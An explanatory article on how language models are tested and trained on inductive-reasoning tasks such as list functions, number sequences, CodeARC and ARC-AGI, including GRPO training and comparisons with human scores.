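# Training language models to infer rules from examples: what ARC and list-function tasks measure, and whether the skill transfers

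## What does it mean to infer a rule from examples?

Inductive reasoning, or induction, means inferring a general rule from particular cases. A child who hears "walked", "jumped" and "played" and then says "goed" has inferred the rule "add -ed" without being told it, and has wrongly applied it to a new word. Psychologists have long given people puzzles that require induction, and AI researchers now give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

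In an inductive task, the model is given a few observations, usually inputs paired with outputs, but not the rule that produced them. It has to state the rule or give the output for a new input. The best-known families of these tasks are ARC, list functions and number sequences. ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus that François Chollet published in 2019, uses coloured grids (an unrelated science quiz has the same abbreviation). List functions turn one list of numbers into another. In number sequence tasks, the model continues the sequence or finds its formula.

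Since 2024 researchers have also used such puzzles as training data, hoping that practice at finding rules will make a model better at other tasks, especially mathematics and programming. Whether it does is disputed. So is what the puzzles measure, since a model might get many answers right without finding any rule. A 2025 paper on CodeSeq, a dataset of number sequences, claims that ARC and list functions contain only superficial regularities. What the puzzles measure affects what training on them can achieve, because a puzzle that rewards something other than induction will presumably teach that instead.

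### Induction and its neighbours

Philosophers normally count deduction, induction and abduction as the three major types of inference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Charles Peirce distinguished them with a bag of beans, an example that nLab's *abductive reasoning* repeats. Deduction works out what follows from given rules or premises. If all the beans in this bag are white and these beans are from this bag, then these beans are white. Induction infers the rule from cases. These beans are from this bag and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are white. Abduction infers the most plausible explanation of an observation, given a set of rules. All the beans in the bag are white and these beans are white, so they probably came from the bag. Only the deduction guarantees its conclusion when the premises are true, because the bag could also hold a black bean and the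 white beans could have come from somewhere else.

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to distinguish induction from abduction. According to the survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), some treat induction as a special case of abduction, while others, influenced by John Stuart Mill, use "induction" for every way of generating a causal hypothesis. A simpler distinction is enough for experiments on language models. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes induction as finding a missing rule from known facts, and abduction as finding missing facts from known rules. In its induction task, the model predicts the next number in a sequence. In its abduction task, the model works backwards from a goal, through given formulas, to the facts that would make the goal true. The paper also includes a deduction task,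 in which the model finds truth values that satisfy a logical formula.

Machine-learning researchers add transduction, predicting the output for a new input without first stating a rule. Someone who has drawn a dozen white beans from a bag and bets that the next will be white, with no view about the bag as a whole, is reasoning transductively. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) states the contrast formally. Given observed inputs *x*<sub>train</sub> and outputs *y*<sub>train</sub>, an inductive solver looks for a function *f* such that *f*(*x*<sub>train</sub>) ≈ *y*<sub>train</sub>, then computes the answer for a new input *x*<sub>test</sub> as *f*(*x*<sub>test</sub>). A transductive solver predicts the answer directly from *x*<sub>train</sub>, *y*<sub>train</sub> and *x*<sub>test</sub>, without constructing *f*.

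Papers use these terms differently. Cao and colleagues count "predict the next number" as induction. *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) classes the same exercise as analogical reasoning, a special form of induction that goes from particular to particular. It contrasts this with finding the sequence's formula. So the meaning of a reported improvement in "induction" depends on what the model had to write, such as the next number or the formula.

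### Why the observations never settle the rule

Suppose a hidden list function turns [5, 2, 8] into [8]. The hypotheses "keep the largest number", "keep the last number", and "keep the numbers above 5" all fit, so one observation isn't enough to choose between them. A second observation, [9, 1, 4] → [9], rules out "keep the last number", which would have given [4]. A third, [7, 9, 1] → [9], rules out "keep the numbers above 5", which would have given [7, 9].

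It is tempting to conclude that the rule must be "largest". But "keep the numbers above 7" fits all three observations too.

| Hypothesis | [5, 2, 8] → [8] | [9, 1, 4] → [9] | [7, 9, 1] → [9] | Its output on [3, 6, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | fits | fits | fits | [6] |
| Last | fits | gives [4] | gives [1] | [2] |
| Above 5 | fits | fits | gives [7, 9] | [6] |
| Above 7 | fits | fits | fits | [ ] |

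A fourth observation, [3, 6, 2] → [6], would rule out "above 7" but not "largest if the list has fewer than ten numbers, otherwise smallest", or a lookup table that stores the four observed answers and returns [0] for everything else. No matter how many observations we add, some rival rule of this kind will fit them all. Philosophers say that the observations underdetermine the rule.

David Hume raised this difficulty in the eighteenth century, when he asked what justifies any conclusion that goes beyond the cases we have experienced. He argued that a strict proof cannot establish such a conclusion and that an appeal to past success would be circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains. Nelson Goodman later sharpened the puzzle with an invented colour. In the version given in Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011), a thing is "grue"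 if it is green and the date is before 2050, or if it is blue and the date is 2050 or later. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" agree on all the evidence but disagree about what emeralds will look like in 2050. The list rule that changes its behaviour at ten numbers has the same structure as grue.

What rescues the solver is a preference among the hypotheses that fit, and the usual preference is for simple ones. Bayes' rule shows where it enters. The probability of a hypothesis *h* after the observations is proportional to

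$$p(\text{observations} \mid h) \times p(h).$$

For a rule that gives exactly one output per input, the left-hand factor is 1 if the rule reproduces every observation and 0 if it misses any. The choice among rules that fit therefore depends only on *p*(*h*), the weight the solver gave each rule beforehand. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) expresses the same preference as a penalty on each hypothesis. When the penalty is −log *p*(*h*), choosing a rule means choosing the most probable one, as in standard Bayesian inference.

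One way to make "simple" precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) presents it as a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. On this measure, the lookup table does badly because it grows with every observation. "Above 7" does slightly worse than "largest" because its program has to include an arbitrary constant, but the size of the gap depends on the programming language.

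Preferring simple rules does not work everywhere either. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no single learner can reach high accuracy on every possible problem. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), a preference for simplicity works in practice because real data are highly compressible, and neural networks are also biased toward it. In puzzles, it also works because a person designed them, and the intended rule is one that people find natural. ARC is explicitly built on this assumption. Finding the rule in such a task therefore partly means guessing which of the rules that fit the examples the designer had in mind.

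Ambiguity is harmless when the possible answers agree on every input. Chen and colleagues illustrate the openness of induction with the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, …, for which both (−1)<sup>*n*</sup> and cos(*n*π) are correct answers. These formulas agree for every whole number *n*, so they are two ways of writing one rule. By contrast, "largest" and "above 7" are different rules, because they can give different outputs on a new input.

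### Three things a test can score

A test can score the rule that the model states, the output it gives on a new input, or the consistency of its rule with the observations. An output is easy to check against the right answer. To check consistency, a computer can run the proposed rule as a program on each observation. Chen and colleagues call the share of observations that the rule reproduces "observation coverage". The stated rule is harder to judge because a correct rule can be worded in many ways in ordinary English, and somebody has to decide whether the model's wording is right.

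In the table above, these scores rank the rules differently. "Above 5" reproduces only two of the three observations but returns the right answer for the new input [3, 6, 2]. "Above 7" reproduces all three observations but gets the new input wrong.

Real models produce both kinds of mismatch. Li and colleagues had a model write many candidate programs for ARC puzzles and kept those that fitted every observation, but about 9% of these programs still gave the wrong test output. Beger, Yi and colleagues reported the reverse case, a right output from a rule the designer did not intend, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC style, and asked for a written rule along with each output grid. In one puzzle the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of the input. Claude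 Sonnet 4 instead proposed sorting the values that occur least often and returning the second smallest. This rule happened to fit the demonstrations and gave the right grid. When OpenAI's o3 model received the puzzles as text, roughly 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure for people was about 7%, but it is less certain because the team could not classify around 19% of the human rules.

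A model can also find the right rule but fail to apply it. When Beger and colleagues presented the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported a larger gap for GPT-4, now a very old model. When the task was to translate invented commands into actions, GPT-4's rules solved more than 80% of problems if a conventional program applied them, but almost none if GPT-4 applied them itself.

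The number of outputs a test asks for also matters. When GPT-4 predicted outputs directly on list functions, it got 65.1% of individual answers right, but got every test answer right for only 39.6% of the rules. A solver that had found a rule should get every answer for it right, apart from slips. Qiu and colleagues took the gap as a sign that GPT-4 reached some of its correct answers without finding the rule.

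*MIRAGE* (2024) gave models the same facts and asked either for the rule or for the output in a new case. In almost all comparisons, the models were noticeably worse at stating the rule. The paper concludes that language models' inductive reasoning does not rely on finding rules. That conclusion seems premature, because most people follow rules of grammar they could not state. Stating a rule poorly is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't using one.

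### Learning in the prompt and learning in training

A language model can learn from examples in two ways. The first is in-context learning, where the examples are in the prompt and the model's parameters don't change. Every puzzle described so far works this way when a model is tested on it. The second is training, which changes the parameters. When researchers train a model on inductive tasks, each training example is a whole puzzle with its own observations and hidden rule. Any particular rule is of little use afterwards, but the model might learn a way of looking for rules that carries over to new puzzles.

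Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers word by word, often with the reasoning that led to them, so the model also learns any mistakes they contain. The examples often come from a larger "teacher" model. Cao and colleagues, for instance, sampled five worked answers per question from each of two teachers and discarded those under 20 words. They did not check the logic of the rest because no reliable automatic check exists.

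In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a scorer grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In most reasoning work, the scorer is an automatic checker that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It may compare final answers for mathematics or run tests for code. For an inductive puzzle, the designer has to make the choice described in the previous section about what to check. A checker that looks only at the final output gives the same reward whether the model used the intended rule or a shortcut that happened to produce the right answer.

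Many of these studies use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same problem several times, say *G* times, and earns rewards *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r<sub>G</sub>*. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

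Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each wrong one roughly −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal.

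That last case is common. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, all *G* attempts succeed or all fail with probability *p<sup>G</sup>* + (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup> (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). For a puzzle the model solves one time in twenty, this is about 66% with eight attempts. Bay and Yearick put the overall share of such wasted groups at 44% on a large collection of real mathematics problems. A set of puzzles is therefore useful for RL only if the model can already solve some of them some of the time.

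Dividing by the standard deviation is controversial. *What Broke & Why* (2026) objects that it inflates the advantages on problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits it. The objection is right about single attempts but can mislead about the total update on a problem. Bay and Yearick prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of GRPO's total update on a problem is proportional to the standard deviation, so evenly split problems still get the most weight. By their formulas, other things being equal, a problem with one success in eight attempts gets about 66% of the weight of an evenly split one under GRPO, and about 44% without the division.

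Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are often used together, so it is harder to tell which one produced a gain. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), for example, describes how training for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 alternated between the two.

### How far is "out of domain"?

After training a model, researchers test it on new problems of the kind it trained on (in-domain) and on problems of a different kind (out-of-domain, or OOD). Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another, so only OOD tests can detect it. The researchers in each study decide what counts as a different kind.

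Papers use "OOD" for very different kinds of test. Qiu and colleagues, who did no training, tested list functions OOD by applying the same rule to longer lists. *DeepSeekMath* used RL on two English-language sets of mathematics problems and counted all its other benchmarks as OOD, including a Chinese school-mathematics test on which the score rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. That gain shows transfer across languages and problem sets, but only within mathematics. Cao and colleagues train a model on number sequences and distinguish two distances from that training, calling logical formulas "symbolic" OOD and detective stories and claims from Twitter "realistic" OOD. An abstract can use the same phrase, "out-of-domain generalisation", for a gain on longer lists and a gain on detective stories.

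Evidence of transfer depends on what caused the improvement as much as on how different the new task is from the training puzzles. A higher score after training on puzzles may come from induction or from habits that any further training could instil, such as writing longer answers or putting the final answer where the checker reads it. To separate these causes, an experiment needs a comparison model that had the same amount of training on something else.

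## What do list-function and number-sequence tasks test?

List functions began as a psychology experiment. Joshua Rule's MIT doctoral thesis, *The child as hacker* (2020), introduced them to study how people learn rules that work like small computer programs. He had already presented the idea in a workshop talk, *Learning list functions through program induction* (2018). The dataset contains 250 functions, all written by hand. 84 of them use only the numbers 0 to 9, and the rest also use 10 to 99. Most of the functions insert, swap or remove list elements, and very few need more mathematics than counting and basic arithmetic.

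*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment that tested people on these functions. Each person did eleven trials on each of ten functions. In a trial, the person saw a new input, typed the whole output list and then saw the correct one. All earlier pairs stayed on the screen. Of the 498 participants, the researchers excluded 106 who finished in under 20 minutes, gave fewer than ten correct answers or kept repeating one response. The main analysis covers 389 people and the first 100 functions.

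Accuracy averaged 52.1% across those functions, ranging from 4.2% on the hardest to 86.8% on the easiest. These figures understate how well people did, because the first answer for each function was a blind guess. Someone who understood every function after one example would normally get ten out of eleven, or 91%. Excluding low scorers could have raised the average, but accuracy was even higher when the team repeated the experiment with people from another recruitment site and excluded only one person. Programming experience made little difference, with people who had none averaging 49% and people who had a lot averaging 53%.

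Rule and colleagues gave the same trials to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, which learned about as many functions as a person at the 25th percentile. *Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)* (2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on 250 list functions. Its prompting method got 42.4% right with one of these models and 65.2% with another. All three models are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best current systems can do.

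### An easy, a medium and a recursive function

| | Example | Rule | How people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | [9, 2] → [9, 9, 2, 2] | Write every element twice | Nearly everyone had it within three examples |
| Medium | [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1] → [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1] | Elements 3, 2 and 1, then the number 4, then elements 5 and 7 | About half never found it |
| Recursive | [3, 9, 7] → [19] | Add up the elements | Mean accuracy well above 50% |

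A solver can find the medium function piece by piece, even though it looks arbitrary. The output always has six elements, the fourth is always 4, and each of the others is copied from a fixed position in the input. People who found the rule usually needed three to five examples.

A recursive rule applies itself to a smaller part of the input. For example, the sum of a list is its first element plus the sum of the rest, and the sum of an empty list is zero. The easy function is also recursive, since it writes the first element twice and then does the same to the rest. A recursive function therefore isn't necessarily hard for people.

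Recursion did make functions hard for the computer model that Rule and colleagues built to imitate human learners. The model searches for a program that fits the examples, using a small set of built-in techniques for revising programs. It found non-recursive solutions to non-recursive problems in 97.0% of runs, but recursive solutions to recursive problems in only 34.4%. It failed every trial that involved adding up a list, reversing it or finding its largest element. This is probably because people already know what a sum is, whereas the model had to build one out of steps such as "first element" and "everything after the first element". How hard a rule is therefore depends on the concepts a solver starts with, just as the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language.

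People did worst on a function that uses the first two elements to select a stretch of the remaining ones. If those two numbers were start and end positions, for instance, [2, 4, 7, 1, 8, 5, 3] would give [1, 8, 5]. A solver has to realise that the first two numbers determine which of the others to keep.

Rule's thesis examined what makes a function hard in general. The length of a function's description predicted difficulty by itself, but the predictions were much better when Rule also considered whether the function needs counting, recursion or separate treatment of different cases. It also helped to consider "visibility", which adjusts the description's length for how hard each symbol in it is to infer. For example, the 4 in the medium function is easier to infer than the 7 in "keep the numbers above 7", because the 4 appears in the same place in every output, while the 7 may not appear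 in the examples at all.

The 250 list functions differ a lot in how much of their rule shows on the surface, so the charge that they contain only superficial regularities can't be right about all of them. Some, such as the medium function, do show most of their rule.

### Number sequences and the general term

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 fits more than one rule. Most people would say the next term is 32, because each term is double the one before. But the same numbers also count the regions inside a circle when we mark one to five points on it and join every pair with a straight line. Under that rule the next term is 31, as long as no three lines cross at the same place.

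To see why, start with the undivided circle, which is one region. Each line we draw adds one region, plus one more for every line it crosses. The number of lines is C(*n*, 2), the number of ways to choose two points from *n*. Any four points produce exactly one crossing, so the number of crossings is C(*n*, 4). The total is

$$1 + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{4},$$

which for six points is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

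The doubling rule gives 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which equals the sum C(*n*−1, 0) + C(*n*−1, 1) + C(*n*−1, 2) + … with *n* terms. The circle formula equals the first five terms of that sum, so the two rules agree for up to five points. At six points the sum has a sixth term, equal to 1, so the circle count is one lower than the doubling rule gives.

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 can reasonably continue with 31. A common way to continue a sequence is to write down the differences between its terms, then the differences between those, and so on until a row looks constant. Here the rows of differences are 1, 2, 4, 8, then 1, 2, 4, then 1, 2, then a single 1. If that last row stays at 1, the next term is 31. For any choice of sixth number, some polynomial fits all six terms.

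The general term of a sequence is a formula that gives the *n*th term directly from *n*. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., it is 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so we can calculate the hundredth term without calculating the ninety-nine before it. "Start at 1 and keep doubling" describes the same sequence but isn't a general term, because it gives each term from the previous one. Asking for the general term is a better test than asking for the next number, because a computer can check the formula against many later terms, which a lucky guess is less likely to pass.

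In CodeSeq, which researchers also use to train models, the task is to find the general term of a number sequence. Chen and colleagues call this "a more advanced and complex form of inductive reasoning" than the other benchmarks in their survey require. Chen is also the first author of CodeSeq, so the ranking isn't neutral. It also can't hold for every sequence, since the general term of 3, 5, 7, 9 is much easier to find than Rule's hardest list functions.

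Number sequences give the solver less information than list functions do. The inputs are always the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the designer cannot choose informative ones. For list functions, Rule and colleagues generated a million sets of eleven input-output pairs per function and kept the set that scored best for variety and for features relevant to the rule. Each output in a sequence is also a single number, whereas an output list can show which elements the rule copied and where it put them.

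### InductionBench: rules from a ranked hierarchy

List-function and number-sequence tasks have no agreed scale of difficulty. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) takes one from formal language theory, which ranks rules for rewriting strings by how much computing machinery they need. The benchmark uses three classes of rules from the bottom of this ranking.

In the first class, what happens to a letter depends only on that letter and the *k* − 1 letters before it in the input. With *k* = 3, for example, the rule "change b to a when it comes right after ba" turns bab into baa. In the other two classes, the change depends on nearby letters of the output, to the left in one class and to the right in the other.

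The designer can adjust the size of the alphabet, the number of rewriting rules that make up the function, and *k*. Hua and colleagues measure the size of the search by counting the ways to choose the rules' conditions. With four letters and three rules, there are 560 ways at *k* = 2 and about 2.8 million at *k* = 4.

These functions also have the unusual advantage that a finite set of observations can determine the answer. In the first class, the outputs for every string of up to *k* letters are enough to identify the function if the solver knows the class and *k*, both of which the prompt gives. Known algorithms can find the function efficiently from these outputs. Rival rules like "above 7" are still possible in principle, but they fall outside the class.

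The models that Hua and colleagues tested did badly anyway. They generated ten functions for each setting and counted how often a model's rules reproduced every observation in the prompt. With four letters and three rules in the first class, OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded on nine functions at *k* = 2, eight at *k* = 3 and only one at *k* = 4. Five other models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, scored zero at *k* = 4. Many failures were partial, since o3-mini recovered 73% of the individual rules at *k* = 4. Some models also split one rule into special cases, giving separate rules for aab, bab and cab instead of "change c to b after ab", which suggests that they had identified the individual cases but not the general rule.

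It's hard to say how much of this was a failure of induction. There are 340 strings of up to four letters in a four-letter alphabet, and the prompt contained twice the minimum number of observations, so a model had to read about 680 pairs at *k* = 4, compared with 40 at *k* = 2. Functions that rank as formally simple can still be hard to find in a list that long. Much stronger models have also appeared since these 2025 results.

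Hua and colleagues found that extra observations lowered scores. With four or five times the minimum number of observations, the share of functions that fitted every observation fell almost to zero. Repeating the same observations to lengthen the prompt lowered scores far less, so length alone didn't explain the drop. They concluded that the models were not refining a hypothesis as evidence came in.

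That reading is reasonable, but the result may count against these models less than it seems to. In the first class, the minimum set already contains every short string, so any new observation has to use a longer one, in which several letters may change at once. The repeated observations, by contrast, were all short. The result still counts against the models, because a good solver could have ignored the longer strings.

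Stronger models may not have this weakness. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and tests whether a model can work out the new ones from examples. GPT-4o-mini got 47.3% right with 512 examples, below the 71.4% it got when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples. GPT-5 got 87.7% with 512 examples, slightly above its 83.7% with the rule alone.

### SyGuS: finding a rule and writing it in a strange language

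SyGuS, short for syntax-guided synthesis, is a competition in which computer programs write other programs. Its string tasks resemble spreadsheet chores, such as turning full names into initials. The solver sees a few inputs with their outputs and must write a program in a small language the task defines.

*Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 31% of these simple SyGuS tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 20%, even though each model had many attempts per task and needed only one to succeed. The models kept using familiar functions that the small language doesn't have, and three rounds of feedback on DeepSeek's errors led it to solve only three more tasks. A search procedure that used GPT-4o's attempts as hints and kept to the permitted language solved about 51 of 70 tasks. A low SyGuS score is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to find the rule.

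### CodeARC: asking for more observations

Unlike the tasks described so far, *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lets the model request more observations. Its 1,114 hidden Python functions come from well-known programming tests and range from beginners' exercises to competition problems. The model starts with ten observations of a function. It can then choose new inputs and see what the function returns, up to a total of 30 observations. It can also submit a program to a checker, which looks for an input on which the program and the hidden function disagree. If the first submission fails, the model sees the counterexample and can try once more.

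Of the 18 models that Wei and colleagues tested, o3-mini did best, succeeding on 59.5% of functions when it could see their names and 52.7% when every function was called "solution". A name like "is_palindrome" reveals the rule, so the second figure is the better measure of induction. It may still be too high, because the functions come from public tests and a model may have seen many of them in training.

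Ten observations were often too few to identify the rule. The first program that o3-mini wrote fitted all ten for 67.6% of the problems but passed the checker for only 38.9%, so for 28.7% of the problems it wrote a program that fitted every observation but implemented the wrong rule.

Raising the limit on observations from 10 to 30 modestly increased o3-mini's success rate across both versions of the benchmark, from 51.3% to 56.1%. The gap between the 38.9% success rate of its first program and the final 56.1% is much larger. This suggests that a counterexample helps more than several inputs the model chooses itself, since a counterexample by definition contradicts the current hypothesis.

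*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) gives a bound on how many good questions are needed to find the right program. If each answer is guaranteed to eliminate at least half of the remaining probability, and the right program started with a probability of 1 in 1,024, then ten questions are enough, unless a wrong program with a higher starting probability also fits all the answers.

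Language models are often too confident in their preferred rule. Chan and Cotterell sampled many programs from a language model and used the model's own probabilities as the prior, *p*(*h*) in Bayes' rule. The program with the highest prior probability was right far less often than that probability implied. A solver that is too sure of its first hypothesis will stop asking questions too soon.

Their procedure still helped most models. It finds an input on which the sampled programs disagree, requests the true output and discards the programs that got it wrong. In November 2026 they reported results for six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on the version of CodeARC without names. With ten starting observations, the procedure raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 29.9% to 41.5%, the best score of the six, and that of Olmo3-7B from 11.3% to 33.2%. Ministral-8B fell from 26.4% to 22.6%.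 Picking the most informative input reduced the number of queries, but other ways of picking, including at random, gave about the same accuracy. The benefit seems to come mainly from keeping several hypotheses and testing them against each other. These are small models, so the results don't show how a leading 2026 system would do.

Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on records of GPT-4o working through similar problems. GPT-4o was shown the hidden function so that it would ask good questions and give good explanations. Llama's success rate rose from 19.3% to 25.3% when it could see function names, but only from 13.7% to 15.0% when it could not. If the training had mainly improved induction, we would expect a clear gain without the names too.

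### What each format makes hard

| Format | Main source of difficulty | What else can lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| List functions | Long descriptions and steps that leave no visible trace | Slips in writing out the list |
| Number sequences | Few observations, at fixed positions | A different rule that also fits |
| SyGuS strings | Combining several text operations | An unfamiliar programming language |
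| InductionBench | Long contexts and several interacting rules | Hundreds of observations to read |
| CodeARC | Longer programs with special cases | Poor questions, or stopping too early |

Given the last column, the task with the lowest score isn't necessarily the one that demands the most induction. GPT-4o's 31% on SyGuS and its zero in the hardest InductionBench setting above have quite different causes. The same caution applies to gains from training. A model that improves on SyGuS may have learned its grammar, and one that improves on CodeARC may have learned to test empty lists and negative numbers. Both skills are useful, but neither would help a model find the general term of a sequence.

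## What does ARC test, and how well do AI systems now do?

François Chollet created ARC to test intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much it practiced. In 2019 he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because practice and prior knowledge can both produce skill. For example, if one person reaches a certain standard in Spanish after three months and another reaches it after three years, the first seems to have learned more efficiently, unless she already spoke Italian.

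This matters for language models because they have read so much. A model that passes a law exam may have seen thousands of similar questions, so its mark is weak evidence of how efficiently it learns. ARC is designed to control for both practice and prior knowledge. Each task has its own rule, so in principle nobody can practise for it, and solving it should require only "core knowledge". *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives objects, basic topology and simple whole-number arithmetic as examples, which children typically understand before the age of four. The tasks require no language or facts about the world.

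Many result tables for language models have a column headed "ARC", "ARC-C" or "ARC-Challenge", which usually refers to the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, and not to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. Chollet's benchmark was later renamed ARC-AGI to avoid this confusion, but the old name is still common. So when a paper reports better "ARC" scores after training on puzzles, the model may have improved at answering school science questions.

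### A small task from examples to answer

An ARC task has a few demonstrations, typically three, and one or more test inputs. Each demonstration pairs an input grid with its output grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts to produce the output grid for each test input, with every cell correct.

Here is a small task in the same style, with R for red, G for green, B for blue and a dot for black:

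```
Demonstration 1         Demonstration 2         Demonstration 3
R R . .    R R . .      . . . R    . . . .      B B . R    . . . R
R . . G  → R . . .      G G . .  → G G . .      . . . R  → . . . R
. . . G    . . . .      G G . .    G G . .      B B . R    . . . R
. . . .    . . . .      . . . .    . . . .      . . . .    . . . .
```

Test input
G . . B
G . . B  → ?
G . B B
. . . .
```

In each demonstration one shape stays and the rest disappear. After the first, the rule could be "keep red", "keep the shape furthest left", "keep the commonest colour" or "keep the largest shape". The second rules out "keep red". The third rules out two more, because blue is furthest left and has four cells to red's three, yet red stays. The four blue cells form two separate shapes of two cells each, so the red shape is the largest. "Keep the largest shape" fits all three demonstrations and gives this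 answer:

```
. . . B
. . . B
. . B B
. . . .
```

The solver has to treat touching cells of one colour as a single object. Counting colours instead would give the wrong output in the third demonstration, so even this very easy task has a rule that depends on slightly more than the most obvious features.

The rule "Keep every shape with at least three cells" also fits all three demonstrations, and it would leave the test input unchanged. As with list functions, the examples alone cannot exclude every alternative rule. The second attempt helps because a solver that finds two plausible rules can submit the answer from each.

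People see an ARC grid as a picture, but language models usually receive it as rows of digits. In a grid with 30 columns, a cell and the one directly below it are 30 digits apart in the text. Some of ARC's difficulty for language models may therefore come from recognising the shapes rather than finding the rule.

### From puzzles to games

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs the benchmark and an annual competition. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but more complex rules. Systems tested on both versions have scored much lower on the second. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) reports that a system built on the language model Grok-4 scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Another system fell from 77.1% to 26.0%. A network with only 7 million parameters, whose paper won ARC Prize's 2025 award for best paper, fell from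 45% to 8%.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. At each step the AI system receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It isn't told which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win. It has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and seeing what changes.

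The score is also different because it compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people who were new to the game. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game using no more actions than the baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, modelling how the game works, working out the goal, and planning. Modelling is the closest to the induction tested by the earlier puzzles. An AI system can do that part well and still score badly, as GPT-5.5 did in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but kept guessing that the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and never settled on reflection. Claude Opus 4.7 had the opposite problem in another game, where it formed a false theory about a progress timer and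 spent its opening moves clicking around based on that theory.

### How people score

Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize recruited non-experts from the general public, and two to ten of them attempted each task. Each task in the final set was solved by at least two people.

That second result shows that untrained people can solve each ARC-AGI-2 task, but a typical person working through all of them would presumably score below 100%. ARC Prize selected and validated the tasks before reporting the figure, and two successes out of ten attempts would be enough for a task to count as solvable.

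The same applies to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. These figures don't conflict, because the score penalises extra actions and the average includes people who got stuck. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, since it makes its models look better. Still, an average is the fairer comparison for a single model, and 100% is closer to what a group of people can do between them.

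### Public, semi-private and private tasks

ARC Prize keeps some test tasks secret because a model that had seen them in training could answer from memory. The public tasks are online for anyone to study or train on. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) lists 1,000 training tasks and 120 evaluation tasks for ARC-AGI-2, although Chollet and colleagues list only 400 training tasks, all from the first version. ARC Prize uses another 120 semi-private tasks to test commercial models such as GPT and Claude, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers. The companies must agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some could leak over time. The last 120 tasks are private and are used for the final competition scores.

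Competition entries run without internet access, so they cannot use GPT or Claude. An entry for ARC-AGI-2 has twelve hours on four modest graphics processors to answer the semi-private and private tasks together. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* calculates that within these limits Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that competitors can download, can write about 62,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per test input. That is enough for one long attempt but not for two.

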